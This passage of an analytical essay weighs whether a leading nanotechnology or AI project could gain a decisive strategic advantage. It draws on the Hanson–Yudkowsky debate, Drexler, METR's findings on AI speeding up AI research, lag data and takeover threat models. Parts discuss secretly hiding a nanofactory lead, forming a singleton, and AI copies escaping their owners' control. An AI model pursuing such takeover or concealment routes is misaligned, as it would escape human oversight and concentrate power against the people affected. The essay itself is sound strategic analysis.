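| 60% | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1 |
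| 90% | 1.125 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 87 |

The project could also give its better tools to its suppliers and use their improved products in its own work. But the suppliers' other customers would get the improved products too. The project would then grow along with the whole economy, which is roughly what happened in computing.

The threshold in the example is 80 percent, so a project can start compounding without being completely self-sufficient. Growth past the threshold can still be slow. At a k of 1.125, the improvement made in each round takes about six rounds to double. That is about six weeks if a round lasts a week, but nearly eighteen years if a round lasts three years. Hanson said the world economy had been doubling faster than that, about every fifteen years.

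Yudkowsky thought molecular manufacturing could make k much higher than software had. Atoms of the same kind are identical, so the environment is full of perfectly made spare parts for a machine that builds with atoms, and a factory that can build solar cells can supply its own energy. A reader objected that a machine cannot bond just any two atoms together, which is Smalley's point about the short list of reactions. Atoms in rock or seawater are also already bonded to others and have to be separated first. The argument is therefore strongest for a mature factory that can refine its own materials, and it gives little reason to expect a high k from the first machines.

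Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He pointed out that a machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. If twenty-five countries were racing, he argued, no country would suddenly achieve self-replication. By the time one had machines that could copy themselves using resources from the environment, others would have machines that could copy themselves from prepared feedstock, and all the countries would still have nuclear missiles.

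However, a missing part protects rivals only if the leader cannot stockpile it. If each new factory needed one imported chip, a state that had already bought a million chips could complete about twenty doublings before running out. A bulky or perishable input would be a much better safeguard, since nobody could hide a reserve large enough for a million factories.

Yudkowsky expected a smooth path mainly because he thought design would be difficult. He considered Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler had assumed that a broken component fails at once, visibly and without side effects. He noted that programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. A nation with a week's lead in replicators would also need weapons and a way to govern, he argued, and it could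 not design those in a week.

He still concluded that races become less stable as each competitor brings more of its supply chain in-house. Today, a laboratory may announce a battery 50 percent better than existing ones that is never heard of again because it is too expensive to manufacture. If factories could rebuild themselves to any new design within minutes, the same announcement could start a military crisis. This is true even if all the competitors start out equal, because whoever makes the next small discovery can exploit it at once.

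### Adding researchers to the loop

Yudkowsky then moved from factories to researchers. He imagined that several countries with mature nanotechnology were racing to run copies of human minds on computers, and that one succeeded a day before the rest. If the copies thought ten thousand times as fast as people, they would do more than a year's work in an hour. They might spend that hour making themselves ten times faster, and would then do more than eleven years' work in the next. Yudkowsky did not believe this would happen, but used it to illustrate a project that contained its own research as well as its own supply chain.

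Hanson asked whether the story assumed factories that could double in much less than a day using cheap local materials. Yudkowsky answered that the story was mostly about the computers already available. He suggested that a cubic metre of advanced nanocomputers and about a megawatt of electricity might be enough to run more researchers than the rest of the world had.

Under this answer, a project needs to be much less self-sufficient. It does not have to produce its own computers if the ones it already owns will last until it has won. Its growth would have a limit, as the growth of the replicators in Drexler's bottle did, but that limit matters to a rival only if the project reaches it before gaining a decisive advantage.

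In a comment beneath the essay, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for considering AI a stronger case than nanotechnology:

- An AI that improves AI is improving the thing that does the improving, so the cycle is tighter.
- There may already be an overhang of computing hardware for a better program to exploit.
- Insight matters more in AI, so one project may be further ahead of the next.
- AI projects differ so much in design that they could not easily trade improvements with each other.

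He added that even if AIs did trade with each other, people could not install the improvements in their own brains. Many AI projects might then advance together and leave humanity behind.

Hanson disputed most of this. He did not see why AIs should gain more from past success than human teams with good tools. He expected progress in AI to need many small insights, as Engelbart's tools had. He argued that new technologies often begin in a confusing variety of styles and then settle on a common one, after which improvements are easier to share. He also listed dependence on suppliers among the influences on how far a winner pulls ahead, since a winner that buys its inputs from others passes some of its gains to them.

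Hanson has so far been right about shared designs. Most leading language models descend from a single architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, and an idea that improves one model will often improve another. The evidence on the tightness of the feedback loop favours Yudkowsky. Engelbart's software helped people to write but could not do any of the research, whereas current AI systems write programs, run experiments and find errors in the systems that will replace them.

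Another reader of the debate described a case that neither man had concentrated on. A company such as Google can benefit from the division of labour by getting what it needs from the rest of the world, while keeping its best improvements to itself. This describes the leading AI companies in 2026 fairly well, since they buy chips on the open market and hold back their strongest models and methods.

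### Drexler's model of AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that people should think of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs some task, and not as a single mind with its own goals. He did not describe an AI breakthrough like the one in *Engines of Creation*.

Research and development consists of tasks too, so AI can gradually take them over. Some systems might propose designs for new ones, while others prepare training data, run the training or test the results. Each better system then speeds up the production of its successors. Drexler regarded this as recursive improvement occurring in the research process as a whole. No individual program has to understand and rewrite itself, and people can inspect what passes from one stage to the next. But he thought improvement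 could become very rapid once AI performed nearly all the tasks.

Drexler's model has changed considerably since 1986, but the change has little direct bearing on premise 4. His process is distributed among many systems, but one company may own them all, just as one carmaker can own the hundreds of machines in its factory and keep the profits. The model doesn't need a self-rewriting mind, which makes it somewhat less mysterious than Yudkowsky's scenario. Whether the gains stay with one owner still depends on who controls the research systems, the chips and the results.

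Drexler's account helps show which inputs count, because a company can have inputs that its own advances do not improve. For example, it employs human researchers, but a better model does not make them think faster. The 60 percent in the toy example should therefore be the share of inputs that the project's own advances improve, which may be much smaller than the share it owns.

### Can software improve itself on the same chips?

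Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied the AI version of this problem in detail. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI could improve its own software ever faster while the stock of chips stayed the same. Their answer depends on a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labour from the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

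2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 percent longer and progress slows down. The threshold is at 1, and r does much the same work as k.

Eth and Davidson judged from past improvements in algorithms that r was probably above 1, but there was little evidence. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures are guesses about what would happen after AI had taken over the research entirely.

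The weak point is the assumption that research needs only labour. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that computing power and labour matter equally, so that research effort rises with the square root of each. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software would take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2, rather than above 1. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the one before. This is a modern form of Hanson's objection, because the project can write its own software but must buy the chips to test it on.

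### The record at Anthropic

The best evidence of a working loop comes from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace of progress there. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

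The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

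If AI doubled the pace of AI progress, it would be making researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two contributed equally before, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must be 3² = 9 times as productive. After allowing for other values and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated a speed-up of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

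The squaring makes her figure very sensitive to METR's estimate. If the shares stay equal and all the acceleration is credited to AI, the required speed-up of labour is as follows.

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithms | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

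The calculation also implies that if AI made Anthropic's researchers nine times as productive, the company would advance only twice as fast, because it could not multiply its chips in the same way. Cotra nevertheless thought the acceleration could compound rapidly, and that a simple extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Her figure for labour is already so large that a further increase might matter even if shortages of other inputs cancelled much of the gain.

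Mowshowitz adds that forecasters had not expected such a large speed-up so soon. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when analysts include models that Anthropic used internally but had not released. An outsider with access only to public models would therefore tend to underestimate a loop inside the company.

Other tests suggest that the loop still has a large gap. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result based on one technique, so it may not be typical. It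 is also compatible with METR's finding, since AI could greatly speed up coding, testing and analysis while people still supplied the best ideas.

### Google's two statements

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. On 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

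The statements conflict less than they appear to. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, much as in Drexler's model. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process ran on its own. Such help could be a major cause of progress without speeding it up, if each new advance was also harder to find. Release frequency is also a poor measure of acceleration. The four Gemini 4 models that Google released in five weeks were variants of one generation, with different trade-offs between speed and depth. The laboratory's position may also have changed between October and late November, or its chief may have described it more generously to a newspaper.

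A task can be almost fully automated and still depend on people. According to The News International, for example, AI writes more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did at least about three-quarters of the work rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Yet about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If those people are the slowest part of the process, a model that writes code twice as fast will mostly give them more to review.

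Google's spending shows how far a leading AI project still is from self-sufficiency. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion in 2026 on infrastructure that its models cannot yet build themselves. A laboratory in that position could still pull ahead of its competitors by using the same purchased chips more cleverly, but not for long without chip factories, construction firms and power stations, most of which it does not own.

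## Would the leader's advantage last?

A laboratory that buys its chips from others may not stay ahead for long, but with fast enough growth a short lead could be sufficient. If capability doubles every d months and the leader's lead time over the next group is L months, then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/d).

When AI time horizons doubled every seven months, a six-month lead meant that the leader's time horizon was about 1.8 times its rival's. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead makes it about 3.2 times as long.

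| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 5.8 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 3 years |
| 1 month | 64 times | 10 months |
| 1 week | 67 million times | 10 weeks |

If assemblers copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 86 times in a day. A leader with enough feedstock and power would have about two million tons of billion-atom assemblers by the time a rival one day behind completed its first.

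Such a ratio lasts only as long as the leader keeps growing. Suppose the leader's feedstock runs out after ten hours, when it has 69 billion machines. A rival with the same supply who starts a day late will have just as many by the 34th hour. The leader has had one day to win, so a short lead is decisive only for a leader who is ready to use it at once.

In "Stuck In Throat", part of the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that he found the speed of AI growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's view to believe, because an AI that doubled its ability in an hour would grow far faster than rival teams could react.

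### A common pool of inventions

Hanson had encountered the fear of a runaway leader years earlier, in a September 1999 discussion of *Dreams of Autarky* on the Extropians mailing list. He wrote that he found it hard to take seriously the idea of a small laboratory or country taking over. His correspondent agreed that a takeover would probably need a large country, or at least a major corporation, but thought even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries if it could slip past their security and cause small explosions at chosen points. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated the problem of taking over the world, which he compared to the failed attempts of the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain in every episode.

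The following July, Chris Hibbert suggested that Hanson had underplayed his best point, which was that people depend on each other for inventions and discoveries as well as for goods, so nobody is likely to make a breakthrough far ahead of everyone else. Hibbert had in mind the computer scientist Bill Joy and Yudkowsky, who feared that someone would take over before the rest could catch up. Hanson answered that he had emphasized this less because the case was not quite as strong for inventions as for goods, though still "reasonably strong".

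He did not explain the difference, but one reason might be that a factory needs deliveries every week, while a laboratory has to read a paper only once. A laboratory can also use everyone else's published results without publishing its own. A leader that does this benefits from shared knowledge as much as its rivals do, and also has its private discoveries.

### Hiding a nanofactory

*Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), an essay in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, assumes that a business rather than a government builds the first nanofactory, and that imitators need a few years to follow, a delay described as historically typical. Much of the essay concerns how the company could protect its lead.

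The company would keep its factory secret and continue to spend heavily and publicly on research supposedly aimed at building one. It could safely borrow the money, since it already knew the research would succeed. Meanwhile it would sell diamonds, cheap carbon nanotubes and slightly better computers as if they were early results. Rivals would conclude that nanofactories were enormously expensive to develop, and would find that the company had already hired many of the experts they needed.

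Broad patents on components could delay competitors for a few months even if a court later overturned them. No employee would know enough to build a factory alone, and factories could be designed to self-destruct if stolen. The company might also share the technology with a few trusted partners to make the market look competitive and discourage new entrants. It would sell computers good enough to dominate the market, but not so good that they made rival work on nanotechnology or AI much cheaper.

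A company following this plan could hardly use its factory without revealing it. If it sold only a few diamonds and computers, it would give up most of the growth that made the lead valuable. *Corporate Cornucopia* also proposes huge floating solar plants to make fuel, which would be hard to miss. It argues that even these might not give the secret away if experts still considered nanofactories impossible, but that secrecy would be pointless in an open race like the space race. Borrowing under false pretences would probably be fraud, and any of the thousands of researchers the company later hired could leak the secret.

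A government would have less of a problem, since it could stockpile weapons without selling anything, classify the work and punish people who talked. The essay's methods seem better suited to the state project that Drexler feared than to the company it describes. But the essay starts by assuming a lead of a few years, so it offers little evidence against Hibbert's claim that such leads are unlikely.

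### Total tech wars

Secrecy also depends on what competitors expect of each other. In "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008, Hanson argued that people can describe any new technology as a war, because some gain more from it than others. If a substantial group believes it is in a fight to the finish, others may have to treat it as one too, which makes the belief self-fulfilling. Each side then shares nothing and puts everything into winning. Hanson thought governments had wasted a lot of money on technological races and tended to overestimate the advantage of being first. He hoped AI companies would seek ordinary profits and accept depending on one another.

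He allowed for one large exception, a group that made the last breakthrough needed to copy human minds onto computers when running a copy cost far less than a human wage. Such a group could gain enormous wealth and might turn it into military power.

Yudkowsky replied that the danger came from the technology and not from how people talked about it. He distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With the second, secrecy lets one participant dominate, but trading results prevents it. With the third, one participant can take over after a single further discovery, even if everyone has shared everything up to then. Fear of a winner can create one only with the second kind, because only there does the outcome depend on whether participants trade. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably of the second kind, but that AI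 was of the third.

This is a large concession about nanotechnology, and it is awkward for Drexler's argument. If sharing would prevent domination, a government that believed in a decisive assembler breakthrough might stop sharing, which would make such a breakthrough more likely.

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky called a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give somebody the option of forming a singleton. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a superintelligence or a democratic world government. Whoever has the option might not use it, or might use it well. Yudkowsky was more afraid of a future without a singleton, in which many powerful parties would waste resources on defence and nobody could stop the worst of them from torturing captive minds.

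Hanson answered that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded to him like a declaration of war, and that such plans might provoke serious conflict for no reason if AIs could not take over easily. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not attacked anyone. Neither reply settles whether AI would be more winner-take-all than anything before it, and Hanson was still asking for an argument that it would be.

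### The frontrunner's gap

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether the leader's advantage would last by comparing its head start with the length of the takeoff. As Grace summarises his chapter, leading projects in history have typically been a few months to a few years ahead. A second project might begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence. Bostrom thought a small team might win if most of the necessary insights were already public and it only had to combine them. Governments would find such a team hard to detect, especially if it had worked in secret from the start.

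Christiano wrote in a reply to Grace's reading group that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A billion-dollar project would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That is about 13 doublings, so the project would need a lead of four years if capability doubles every 3.6 months, or three months if it doubles every week.

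Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies of the main countries or steal what it needed. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a government was much more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize everyone else's. He made an exception for a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research capacity abruptly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent.

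The participants also argued about precedents. Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that epidemics and many local allies had helped them. Fox also thought the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would be unlikely to have collapsed after losing a few cities. The American monopoly lasted four years, which suggests that a leader with a large military advantage may still be unable, or unwilling, to stop the next country from catching up.

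### Does a faster race lengthen the lead?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could still become dominant in a continuous takeoff. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, as the Germany of 1939 might have conquered the world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months.

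Kokotajlo also used his model to answer the claim that a leader must invent more than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use all public ideas plus its own private ones, so the leader only has to hoard more ideas than any other single project. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better, since it has fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for a much shorter time. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb.

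A few months later Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in his own argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 private ideas and its rival gains 30 a year, so the rival is three years behind. If shared progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 a year and closes the same gap in less than four months.

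In that example the leader is no nearer to domination than before. Its lead fell from three years to four months, but the lead it needs also fell, from 30 years to three. It still has about a tenth of the lead it needs, because L and d in the formula shrink together. The leader gains only if the acceleration comes largely from work it does not share. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars in a strong wind. If the wind supplies most of the acceleration for both, the distance between them may grow slightly, but the car behind soon needs much less time to cover it.

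So it matters a lot what is speeding up research at companies like Anthropic. If it is mainly AI models that competitors can also rent or build, leads should get shorter as progress gets faster. If the most useful models stay inside the company that made them, its lead might stay the same number of months, with more progress in each month. Kokotajlo thought that even in a takeoff lasting several years, a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start. He imagined it gaining control of a government through lobbying and persuasion rather than by fighting.

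### Small lumps

Hanson's case for short leads relies on the size of individual innovations. In 2008 he wrote that the best competitor pulls further ahead when success depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones, and that information leaks narrow the gap by letting others copy the best. Life on Earth descends from a single winner, but the results of farming and industry were much less lopsided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

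In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional larger one. He adds that academic progress, measured by how often other papers cite each paper, is not lumpy in any field. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he writes that unusually lumpy citations in AI could change his mind.

The test is fair for published research, but citations don't count discoveries that a company keeps secret. They also measure influence on other researchers, which may differ greatly from how much a discovery improves a system's abilities. Even if each advance is small, a company that keeps hundreds of them to itself can be as far ahead as one that makes a single great discovery. It would be less likely to gain that lead overnight, though, and a rival that missed any one of the improvements would lose little.

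*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) presents the same reasoning alongside Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services. Hanson explains that Drexler's argument concerns lumpy tasks, while his own concerns lumpy innovation. If separate firms supply many narrow services, no single system has a task broad enough to require taking over the world. Hanson compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx's prediction that capitalism would leave each industry with one monopolist. Most scholars now reject that prediction because firms stay smaller when buying something works better than making it.

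Hanson also quotes Peter McCluskey, who directly links Drexler's ideas about the two technologies by observing that Drexler took the "self-" out of self-improvement much as nanofactories had taken it out of nanobot self-replication. But Rohin Shah, a critic whom Hanson also quotes, expected unified AI agents to overtake collections of services, because in machine learning a single system trained on the whole task had usually beaten one assembled from parts. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 are closer to Shah's prediction, since one model translates, writes code and answers medical questions. But several companies sell such models, so broad systems have not yet produced a monopolist.

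### The lag in 2026

Current lags are fairly short. Many of the closest followers release open-weight models. They publish the numbers a trained model runs on, so anyone with suitable computers can use and modify it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, where the top score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

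In a separate comparison by country, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests, and both had an interest in the result.

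| Follower | Lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index | 4 months | 2.2 times | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 times | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.8 times | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government estimate | 8 months | 4.7 times | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4, its developer's estimate | 3–6 months | 1.8–3.2 times | Council on Foreign Relations |

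These advantages are only illustrative, because they apply METR's doubling time for software tasks to lags measured on other tests. A model that can handle tasks four times as long also does not make its owner four times as strong. Still, the advantages are far below Christiano's factor of 10,000, which a seven-month lead would produce only if capability doubled about every 16 days.

If lags had shrunk in step with the doubling time, the seven-month average would have fallen to about three and a half months. The four-month figure for open-weight models is close to that, but the estimates of six to eight months are not. The evidence is too mixed to say whether faster progress is making leads shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may even be growing, because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster.

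All these comparisons concern models that outsiders can test. If the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and its follower releases at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. The follower may hold models back as well, so the public lag can also overstate the real one. Government limits on release can add to the discrepancy. A rule that delays a model's release keeps customers and foreign rivals from using it, but unless the rule also covers internal use, the company's own researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

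### Access, know-how and control

A company that rents out a model gives its customers much of the benefit, but it can still raise the price, restrict the uses or cut them off. Drexler proposed something similar with limited assemblers, which would have made only what their programs allowed. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, though the people who have copies may still not know how to train a better model.

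Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, and far more to train its successor. By contrast, a rival who stole one unrestricted assembler, with its designs and a supply of feedstock, could use it to build an industry. Theft would therefore end a lead in nanotechnology much faster than a lead in AI, and controls on equipment would do less to protect that lead.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, most of the remaining differences would come from unequal computing power and data. He thought ideas were harder to control than computing power, which governments could control to some extent. The United States is trying to do so with its chip controls. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Chinese companies responded by concentrating on open-source models built with "good enough" technology.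 China has still gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, so the controls have not kept its companies far from the frontier.

Sharing know-how makes the race closer. Bostrom argued that this lowers the chance that a small group will monopolise AI, but also makes it harder for the leader to stop and fix a problem. In his example, a safety method takes six months to add once the AI otherwise works. A company four months ahead would lose its whole lead by waiting, while one eight months ahead would still be two months ahead.

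Openness can even help a small group win. A large project has a big advantage when every project must make all the discoveries itself. But if the whole field shares everything except one last insight, a team's chance of finding it may be roughly proportional to its size, so a small laboratory could find it first. The laboratory would benefit only if it already had enough computing power to use the insight, which is less likely when training the best models requires enormous data centres.

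Control can stay concentrated even if access and know-how spread widely. Millions of customers may use a model while a few executives decide how it behaves and who gets the next version. Conversely, Grace pointed out that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if many owners directed its copies. Bostrom's warning about similar designs applies here, because copies with the same hidden flaw might all escape their owners' control.

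A government could also take over a leading company without ending its lead. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor the leading projects or take them over. A participant in Grace's group said a government could more easily nationalise the most successful project than find and ban all the small ones. The leading force would then be a state, as Drexler presumed in 1986, even though a private company had built the technology and other companies were only months behind.

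## How fast would a new capability change the economy?

A company or country that is months ahead still has to turn its lead into wealth or weapons. In 2010 Robin Hanson said that manufacturing was only about 15 percent of the economy, so even a technology that made it free would leave most costs in place. He had used the same figure in the 1990s against claims about home nanofactories. The figure also puts a rough ceiling on how much cheap production could add to total output.

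Suppose manufacturing became free, and its workers and equipment moved to other industries where they were just as productive. The other 85 percent of costs would remain, so the economy could produce

1 ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 1.18

times as much of everything, a gain of about 18 percent. An economy growing at 3 percent a year gains that much in five and a half years. Most of the benefit would also come early. If manufacturing became only ten times cheaper, output would still rise by 16 percent, and a further hundredfold fall in cost would add just two percentage points.

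This is a ceiling only if people want goods and services in fixed proportions. If they kept spending 15 percent of their income on goods as prices fell, a thousandfold drop in cost would multiply real output by 1,000^0.15, or about 2.8. People in rich countries have generally spent a smaller share on goods as goods got cheaper, so Hanson's figure is probably closer to the truth. Cheap machines might also lower costs in mining, energy and construction, which the 18 percent leaves out. The ceiling also matters less to a government than to consumers, because the same military budget would buy a thousand times as many weapons if they became a thousand times cheaper to make.

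Supporters of nanotechnology had another reason to expect a larger effect, which was that one nanofactory could build another. The Foresight Institute predicted that this would cut the time needed to double the stock of capital to days or less. A shorter doubling time raises the rate of growth until materials, energy or demand runs short, whereas a lower cost raises output only once. Hanson allowed for this in the last of his five scenarios, in which manufacturing plants copy themselves.

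### Technical and economic takeoff

John Storrs Hall, one of the supporters in the Nottingham debate, distinguished between when a technology works and when it changes the economy. In slides published by the Foresight Institute, he gave computers two takeoff points. The technical one was the von Neumann architecture, which keeps programs in the same memory as data, so that one program can write or translate another. The economic one came when businesses used computers for engineering, accounting, databases and controlling industrial processes.

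Hall thought the exact path to a technical takeoff mattered little, because engineers would do everything differently afterwards. For many technologies, he thought the key was "autogeny", roughly the ability of a technology to build itself. By that standard, an assembler would take off technically when it made its first working copy. Its economic takeoff would come later, once there were feedstock, product designs and customers.

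A new capability can take decades to change the economy. Engineers had stored-program computers running by 1949, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not clearly pick up until the mid-1990s. A government using assemblers to build weapons would not need customers, but it would still need designs and feedstock.

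### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for a slow AI economic takeoff is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades even if models keep improving quickly. By "normal" they mean that people should think about AI as they would about any other powerful general-purpose technology, not that it is minor or predictable.

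In slides for a conference talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. The first is the invention of methods, the second is the development of products that make those methods usable, and the last two are the spread of those products through society.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
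| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliable results |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. For instance, an AI model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. METR's time horizons also belong in the first row of the table because they measure what models can do in tests.

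Narayanan cites estimates that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the hours in which people used it. These figures predate agents that can finish a day's programming without help, so both the hours and the savings are probably larger now. But even if people used AI for 40 percent of their working hours, saving a quarter of those hours would free only a tenth of their working time.

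In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor think the early surge came from people trying ChatGPT out of curiosity, which takes much less time than changing how one works.

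Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect, a British magazine, describes two examples. Hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads. This caution can be hard to see in surveys. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

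Radiology is harder for believers in rapid change to explain, because AI has performed well in it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would clearly outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says nobody has explained this by identifying a skill at which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

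### Electric motors and horses

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* explains that electric motors existed in the late 1800s but did not transform factory production until about fifty years later. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. To benefit fully, they had to redesign the building and its equipment around many small motors.

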